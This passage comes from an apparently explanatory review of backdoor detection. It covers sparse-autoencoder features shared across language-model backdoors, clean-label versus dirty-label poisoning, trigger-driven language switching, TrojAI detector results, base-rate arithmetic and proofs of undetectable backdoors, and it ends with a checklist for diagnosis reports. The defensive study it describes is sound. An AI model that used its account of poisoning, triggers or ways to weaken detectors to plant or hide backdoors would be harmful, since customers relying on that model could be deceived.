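This is good evidence that the backdoors have something in common, since the team chose the features without using these four. But no feature had a strong effect on all four. A defender would need triggered prompts to learn that F25828 removes the refusal backdoor but has no effect on the sentiment one.

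The shared features also failed on a backdoor in which the model had learned a broad association between the year 2027 and Israel. Only two features consistently controlled that behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, whereas this backdoor is a bias on one subject.

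For detection, they trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six base models. These averages include the backdoor used for training, and without it they range from 0.56 to 0.79, according to the paper's detailed results. The averages exclude the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier's AUC was 0.52.

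The classifier beat the simpler probes and directions on five of the six base models, but its results were unstable. On the password backdoor in Llama 3.1, two kinds of classifier trained on the same features had AUCs of 0.46 and 0.98, and telling which one to use would require access to triggered prompts.

This experiment comes closer to detection than the others because the defender does not need to know the suspect model's trigger. But the defender still has to learn from a backdoored model with the same base as the suspect model, and has to see a triggered prompt before the classifier can flag anything.

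Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to prevent backdoors. They blocked the shared directions during fine-tuning, which reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%. To check for side effects, they compared scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four possible answers per question. The scores hardly changed, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with or without the protection, no better than guessing, so the test could not have revealed any damage to those two models.

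### Clean-label backdoors and ordinary features

Even if backdoors share some features, how the attacker labels the poisoned samples may affect how the model represents the trigger. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared dirty-label and clean-label backdoors across three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three datasets and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a phrase and a style), for a total of 54 combinations. For each combination, they had a clean model and knew the trigger and the target.

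They ran texts with and without the trigger through the clean and backdoored models, and measured how far each model favoured the target label over the true one. The part of the shift that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

where g is the target label's score minus the true label's. P and C in the first position stand for the poisoned and clean models, and T and C in the second for triggered and clean text. For a phrase trigger in Gemma-2, the total shift was 18.7. Adding the trigger in the clean model contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone contributed nothing measurable, and the combination contributed the other 18.2.

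That is what a working backdoor should look like, so the more informative result is which features produced the shift. Zeng and colleagues sorted the most important ones into four roles. These examples show the average activation of one feature of each kind:

| Role | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean text | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
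| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

Interaction features were the most common in all 27 dirty-label combinations and made up 47% of the important features overall. Mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label combinations, at 46%. This makes sense because in a clean-label attack the model learns the trigger alongside genuine features of the target class. It also suggests that clean-label backdoors are harder to remove without side effects, since the model also uses mixed features for ordinary classification.

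The boundary between the roles is partly arbitrary. A feature is "mixed" if it fails the other tests, and an interaction feature must be roughly twice as active with the trigger in the backdoored model as in any other condition. The mixed feature in the table would count as an interaction feature if the required ratio were 1.5. However, the threshold alone is unlikely to explain a preference that holds in all 27 combinations of each kind.

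Zeng and colleagues argue that this difference explains why defences work on one kind of attack and fail on the other. On Llama 3.1, two defences reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, while a third had the opposite pattern. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test whether those defences acted on the features in question. The comparison also uses identical no-defence success rates for all three models, and these don't match the rates elsewhere in the paper. For example, it reports a success rate of 80.4% for one attack on Llama after a defence, but another table gives 61.2% for the same attack with no defence.

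To test whether the suspicious features cause the behaviour, the team replaced the features' activations with those of a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the success rate of both kinds of attack fell to 15.4% or less in every combination. With only the public base model, it fell to 28.2% or less, and clean accuracy was at most 4.1 points below that of a model without a backdoor.

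In this part of the study, the team chose the features without using the trigger or the target. They compared each feature's average activation on incoming texts with its average on a few clean ones, divided the difference by the normal variation, and selected the features with the largest shifts. This is closer to a defender's situation, but the size of the shift depends on how many incoming texts carry the trigger. The interaction feature in the table averages 0.4 on clean text and 14.1 on triggered text, so if one text in a hundred carried the trigger, its average would rise only to 0.54. The paper also reports the lowest attack success rate that the method achieved with little loss of accuracy. A defender without triggered texts could not measure that rate, and so could not use it to choose the best settings.

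### Features that recognise the trigger but don't control the behaviour

Zeng and colleagues changed many features at once. Antoun and colleagues examined more closely where in a model such changes work, using Gaperon, the family of models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They knew the triggers and the behaviour, and they used clean prompts for comparison, including ordinary translation requests, instead of a clean model. Without the translation requests, a feature for French text could have looked like a feature for the trigger.

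Each autoencoder was trained on one of three kinds of activation: the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its feed-forward part, or the residual stream, to which both add their output. The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Language and location | F1 for recognising the trigger | Clean prompts that switch when a feature is amplified | Fall in switching when features are suppressed |
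|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every location had a feature that detected the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream had much control over the language. One reason may be that an attention or feed-forward feature is only one of many contributions to the residual stream, so removing it changes very little if the signal has already arrived by another route.

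Some features appear too late in the network to cause the switch to French. In layer 31, suppressing the features most closely associated with the French trigger left the switch rate slightly higher, at 77% compared with 71%. Antoun and colleagues think the output language is already determined by this point, so the features reflect it.

Several features can also do the same job. Suppose two features each add 3 to the score for French, and the model switches if the total is above 2. Suppressing either feature leaves a score of 3, so the model still switches, and each feature would appear irrelevant if tested separately. This may have happened when Bricken and colleagues suppressed a single feature.

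The German results were the opposite, in that suppression worked but amplification did not. Gaperon's training data contained very little German, and the team suspects that a single feature is too weak to make the model write German without the trigger. A feature can therefore contribute to a behaviour even if amplifying it doesn't produce that behaviour.

Suppression had small side effects in the best French case. It cut the switch rate from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were in English, so the model was not simply producing nonsense. However, this check covered only the language of the text, not its quality.

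Inserting the autoencoder can have a larger effect than the suppression because it never reconstructs activations perfectly. In one case, inserting it reduced the French switch rate to 0% before the team had suppressed anything, so the drop could not be credited to a feature. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a test only if the model still switched at least half the time with the autoencoder in place. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the reconstruction error back after changing the features.

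### Searching without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know them. Some features still made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts or German on 93%. But any model that can write French probably has a feature for French, so finding one doesn't reveal a backdoor. The team still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test, so only the autoencoder training was blind.

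*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that requires only the fine-tuned model and its base, without the training data or any knowledge of the behaviour. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through both models and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions.

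The averages often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained to express love for cats, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

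The study covered 33 models that had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference or a word game. The researchers did not test backdoors that depend on a trigger. The signal also seems to result partly from training on a single topic, since it mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. An attacker who hides a few poisoned samples in a large ordinary dataset would create a similar mix, so the method may find far less in a model poisoned this way than in narrowly trained laboratory models.

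## How far a positive or negative result can be trusted

Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. If half the networks it screens have a backdoor, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 has a backdoor, under 2% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

### How common backdoors are

| | Half have a backdoor | One in 1,000 has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
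| Networks screened | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90% of 500 = 450 | 90% of 100 = 90 |
| False alarms | 5% of 500 = 25 | 5% of 99,900 = 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 450 / 475 = 95% | 90 / 5,085 = 1.8% |
| Backdoored share of unflagged networks | 50 / 525 = 9.5% | 10 / 94,915 = 0.01% |

In general, if a share p of networks has a backdoor, the probability that a flagged network is one of them is

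TPR × p / ( TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) )

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. It is often easier to work with odds. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. If there is no alarm, the odds fall by a factor of 9.5.

Nobody knows what share of networks are backdoored. A customer with other reasons to distrust a supplier should assume higher odds than someone who picks a popular network at random. If one network in 1,000 is backdoored, an alarm justifies a closer look but is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

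To make half the alarms correct at that rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because a detector that raises no false alarms on n clean networks could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would therefore take more than 3,300 clean networks without a false alarm. The largest test set in TrojAI had 504 networks, 252 of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 252 could still have a false positive rate of 1.2%, and only 7% of its alarms would then be correct.

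A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, alarms from both would raise the odds of a backdoor from 1:999 to 324:999, or about 24%. But some clean networks seem to set off false alarms in many detectors at once.

### Clean networks that look backdoored

Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, because consistent mistakes and adversarial patches can both make a clean network look backdoored. The programme's test team tried to limit both causes by requiring high accuracy and using adversarial training, which teaches a network with inputs altered to fool it. The competing teams still had to filter out false alarms.

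To find the clean networks that were misjudged most often, the evaluators counted how many teams' best detectors got each one wrong. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were misjudged by at least half the teams. In each of the other three rounds, no more than two clean networks were misjudged by that many teams.

Some of this agreement could be coincidence. If four teams each flagged 10% of clean networks at random, two or more of them would agree on about 5%. But the clean networks that more than one team flagged also had features in common. In Round 5, half of the 36 were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible sources. In several rounds, they also had stronger adversarial training than other clean networks, so this training, which was meant to make clean networks easier to recognise, may have made them harder to recognise.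 These patterns did not appear in every round, and many networks with the same settings caused no false alarms.

However, the detectors did not all make the same mistakes. In Round 3, the evaluators combined 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross-entropy of 0.148 on withheld networks, compared with 0.233 for the best single team. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.69. A second detector is therefore useful, particularly if it is built on a different idea, but its alarm should not count as fully independent evidence.

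The evaluators also tested whether natural trojans are as strong as planted triggers. They optimised patches to make clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11 misclassify signs. Patches that covered at least half the sign often worked on both kinds of network. On backdoored networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger by accident. Apart from those cases, no patch about the size of the planted triggers worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

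This suggests that a small pattern with a success rate near 100% is much more likely to be a planted trigger than a natural one. Reese and colleagues also conclude that natural weaknesses do not appear to have interfered with the programme's scores. The experiment can't support that conclusion for the whole programme, because Round 11 had only one clean network, out of 108, that at least half the teams misjudged, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to explain.

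### Why the network cannot reveal intent

A natural trojan need not involve anything that looks like a trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to treat a pitch as evidence of a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The network would behave the same way if an attacker had poisoned the data to teach it that association.

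The evaluators looked for such weaknesses in a network trained on more than a million satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 than for pictures taken at other times, and the difference was about 14 times its standard error. The evaluators had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but probably not enough to explain a difference that large. The difference may partly reflect region rather than hour, since satellites pass over different places at different times. The evaluators did not check whether backdoor detectors flag networks with weaknesses like this.

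Examining a network's weights cannot show whether someone planted an association deliberately. An attacker and a careless clinic could assemble the same photographs of malignant lesions with pen marks on them. If both trained a network on these photographs with the same procedure and random choices, the two networks would be identical, so any test would give the same result for both. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the network, such as records of who collected the data and who could change it.

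Some triggers make an innocent explanation implausible. For example, ordinary text is very unlikely to teach a language model to give harmful answers after the word "CalatheaOrnata". But that inference also depends on outside knowledge of what ordinary text contains. Whether the weakness was planted matters to a customer who wants to blame the supplier, but less to one deciding whether to use the network, because outsiders may be able to exploit the weakness either way.

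Controlling what goes into training can provide better evidence about a supplier. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a network while posing as an ordinary customer. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can find out what an honestly trained network looks like. If the delivered network is very different, the authority has reason to suspect the company.

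Berta and colleagues look for semantic backdoors, in which the attacker secretly extends a class to cover unrelated natural images. For example, CIFAR-10 has no flowers, but an attacker could train a network to label every flower "truck". The images contain no added pattern to find. A clean network also has to put a flower into one of its ten classes, and it may assign far more unfamiliar images to some classes than to others. Berta and colleagues call natural inputs that activate a class in a clean network "unintended" semantic backdoors.

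Their authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored reference models. It then gives the suspect network θ the score

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over the clean models θᵢ

where d measures how differently two networks respond to the same set of images. The authority chooses the threshold that maximises J, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and the detector with rates of 90% and 5% has a J of 0.85.

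On normally trained networks, the J of five existing detectors ranged from 0 to 0.50. One of them, K-Arm, searches for small triggers, which these backdoors don't have. The authority's method reached a J of 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, when it compared networks on ordinary test images. It reached 1.00 on both when the authority also asked for mild adversarial training.

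The comparison is not quite fair to the other detectors, because most of them don't use the full training data or reference models trained with the same recipe. A perfect result on 14 clean networks is compatible with a false positive rate of almost 20%. Even a reliable negative result would cover only the network the authority ordered, and the company might treat other customers differently.

### From one test set to another

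TrojAI provides unusually good evidence of how detectors perform on networks their designers have not seen. The test team trained 19,264 networks, from tiny ones to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, competitors received some of the networks to develop their detectors, then submitted the detectors as self-contained software. NIST ran it on withheld networks with no internet connection, so competitors could not inspect the test networks by hand or adjust a detector partway through.

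Detectors often overfit to the networks they were developed on. In Round 4, three early submissions from the team of Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did very well on their development networks but poorly on the withheld ones. The next version did worse on the development networks but better on the withheld ones, and met the round's target. A published score on development networks could therefore be very misleading. The evaluators found no sign that teams had also tuned their detectors to the withheld test set through repeated submissions, since scores on a further holdout set were about as good.

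Even detectors that scored well on withheld networks in one round did not always do well in other rounds. The evaluators ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from all three rounds, which were all image classifiers. One team's Round 3 detectors did well in that round but poorly in the other two, and another team's Round 4 detectors did well only in Round 4. By contrast, the Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors generalized better with each successive round.

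Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that teams needed significant work to adapt when moving from images to text. They also found that many detectors worked well despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to the network's accuracy, the type of trigger, and training settings such as the learning rate. This is a problem for customers, who can usually identify a network's architecture but may not know what learning rate the supplier used.

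Most test backdoors work almost every time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept one that works less often. The programme tested detectors on networks it had rejected because their backdoors were too weak. In the question-answering models, these backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the official test required 0.75, yet the median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC.

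Results were much less stable for larger language models. Four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test set of 12 models. On models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. These samples are tiny, but they show that a detector can score perfectly on one test and still have a serious weakness.

Trigger inversion, arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, did especially well in later rounds with larger networks. The main alternative, statistical analysis of the weights, was fast and worked best on small networks with reference models available. Reese and colleagues overstate the difficulty of finding simple backdoors when they say that today's massive language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-output backdoors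 in its tests, although none of those models had more than 14 billion parameters.

Published evaluations are often less demanding than TrojAI. They rely heavily on very small images, and Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of defence papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. The remaining papers leave out an important case, because attackers who know about a detector can often weaken it.

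Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On CIFAR-100, Spectral Signatures, which removes outlying training samples, often preserved clean accuracy reasonably well but left the backdoor working:

| Share of training set poisoned | Clean accuracy after the defence | Attack success rate after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54% | 41% |
| 1% | 58% | 64% |
| 5% | 55% | 80% |
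| 20% | 47% | 95% |

These figures are averages over several attacks and architectures. Clean accuracy after the defence was 69% without any poison. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy could easily prefer Spectral Signatures to a defence that removed more of the backdoor.

The high poisoning rates help explain the failure, because Spectral Signatures stops working when poison makes up too much of a class. Each class is 1% of CIFAR-100, so if an attacker relabels the poisoned images as a single target class, poisoning 0.5% of the training set makes a third of that class poison, and poisoning 5% makes it over 80% poison. The team also used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge may have understated what some defences can do. The results are a reason not to use a method outside the conditions it was designed for, though a defender often can't tell whether those conditions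 hold.

In a separate test, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors found networks with a working BadNets backdoor but missed those backdoored by Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

Poor coverage makes a negative result much weaker. Suppose that half of the backdoors an attacker might plausibly use are small patches, which our detector finds 90% of the time. The other half are style triggers, which it flags only 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean networks. Its overall true positive rate is then 47.5%. If it raises no alarm, the odds of a backdoor fall by a factor of only 1.8, rather than the 9.5 we would get if it found 90% of all backdoors.

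### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors could reduce many of these errors, but there are limits to what any detector can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Here, undetectable means that for every efficient test,

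Pr[ test flags a backdoored network ] ≈ Pr[ test flags a clean network ]

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If no efficient test can detect a backdoor, any efficient detector will have practically equal true and false positive rates, so an alarm leaves the odds that the network has that backdoor practically unchanged.

The strength of the result depends on the tester's access. For any model, a tester with only black-box access cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

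For a tester who also has the weights and training data, the proofs cover only two ways of training. The first is random Fourier features, which learns a simple rule from random functions of the input. Its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The second trains a type of network with one hidden layer, and its proof assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are hard to detect.

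Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk. The impossibility claim is too broad if it means all backdoors. A backdoor triggered by a sticker on a stop sign is still detectable, and the white-box proofs don't cover the deep networks that most detectors examine. The advice about untrusted parties is reasonable when the supplier is skilled and controls the training, because a negative result can't rule out the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues construct.

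*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies when a defender can distinguish a trigger from ordinary inputs as it arrives. In the paper's version of the problem, the attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. Defence is possible only because the attacker's method has to work for a trigger chosen at random.

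If computing time is unlimited, the answer essentially depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label a number positive if it is above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. If the threshold is 5 and the attacker wants to make 8 negative, the threshold has to move past 8, which also changes the label of every number in between. An attacker limited to such simple rules can't change the label of one random input without changing others, but richer classes give the attacker more freedom to do so.

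A defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. Some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, are easier to defend than to learn. However, if a strong cryptographic assumption about hiding how programs work holds, no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized logical circuits. Large neural networks can also represent very complicated functions, so the positive results offer no general guarantee for them.

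A newer result is more favourable to defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned samples. If a network learns to recognise a trigger from those samples, a defender's network can learn to recognise it through the same training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If that rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

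Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easier trigger, but both stayed at chance with the harder one.

The theorem doesn't contradict the proof of undetectable backdoors, which assumes an attacker who controls more than the labels. It also doesn't show that a customer can detect a backdoor, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a customer with a newly downloaded model doesn't have.

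### What a diagnosis report should include

A bare "passed" or "failed" doesn't tell the customer how much to change their mind. A useful report would give these details:

- What the tester had access to. This includes the exact version of the weights, any training data, the number of clean samples, and where the samples and reference models came from. If the supplier provided them, the customer should know.
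- The controls. The tester should run the same procedure on a clean network and on harmless inputs that are as unusual as the suspected trigger. Planting a known backdoor in a similar network shows whether the method would have found one. Repeated runs are important too, because when Abad and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.
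- The calibration on clean models. The report should say how many there were, how similar their training was, how many the detector flagged, and whether the tester chose the threshold before seeing the suspect network's score. It should also say what an alarm would mean at several plausible base rates.
- A causal test. If there is a candidate trigger, the tester should add it to new inputs and measure the attack success rate in both the suspect network and a clean one. If there is a suspicious neuron or feature, the tester should suppress and amplify it. Without such a test, the finding is an anomaly and not yet a demonstrated backdoor.
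- The triggers not covered. Examples are large patches, changes of style, ordinary objects, triggers that work on only one source class, and triggers that rarely work.

A negative result for a road-sign network might read: "We had the weights and 200 clean images from our own cameras. We searched all 43 classes for patches covering up to 5% of the image and found none. The same search found 18 of 20 such patches in networks we had backdoored ourselves, and falsely flagged 2 of 60 clean networks. We did not test for style triggers, ordinary objects or triggers that affect only one kind of sign."
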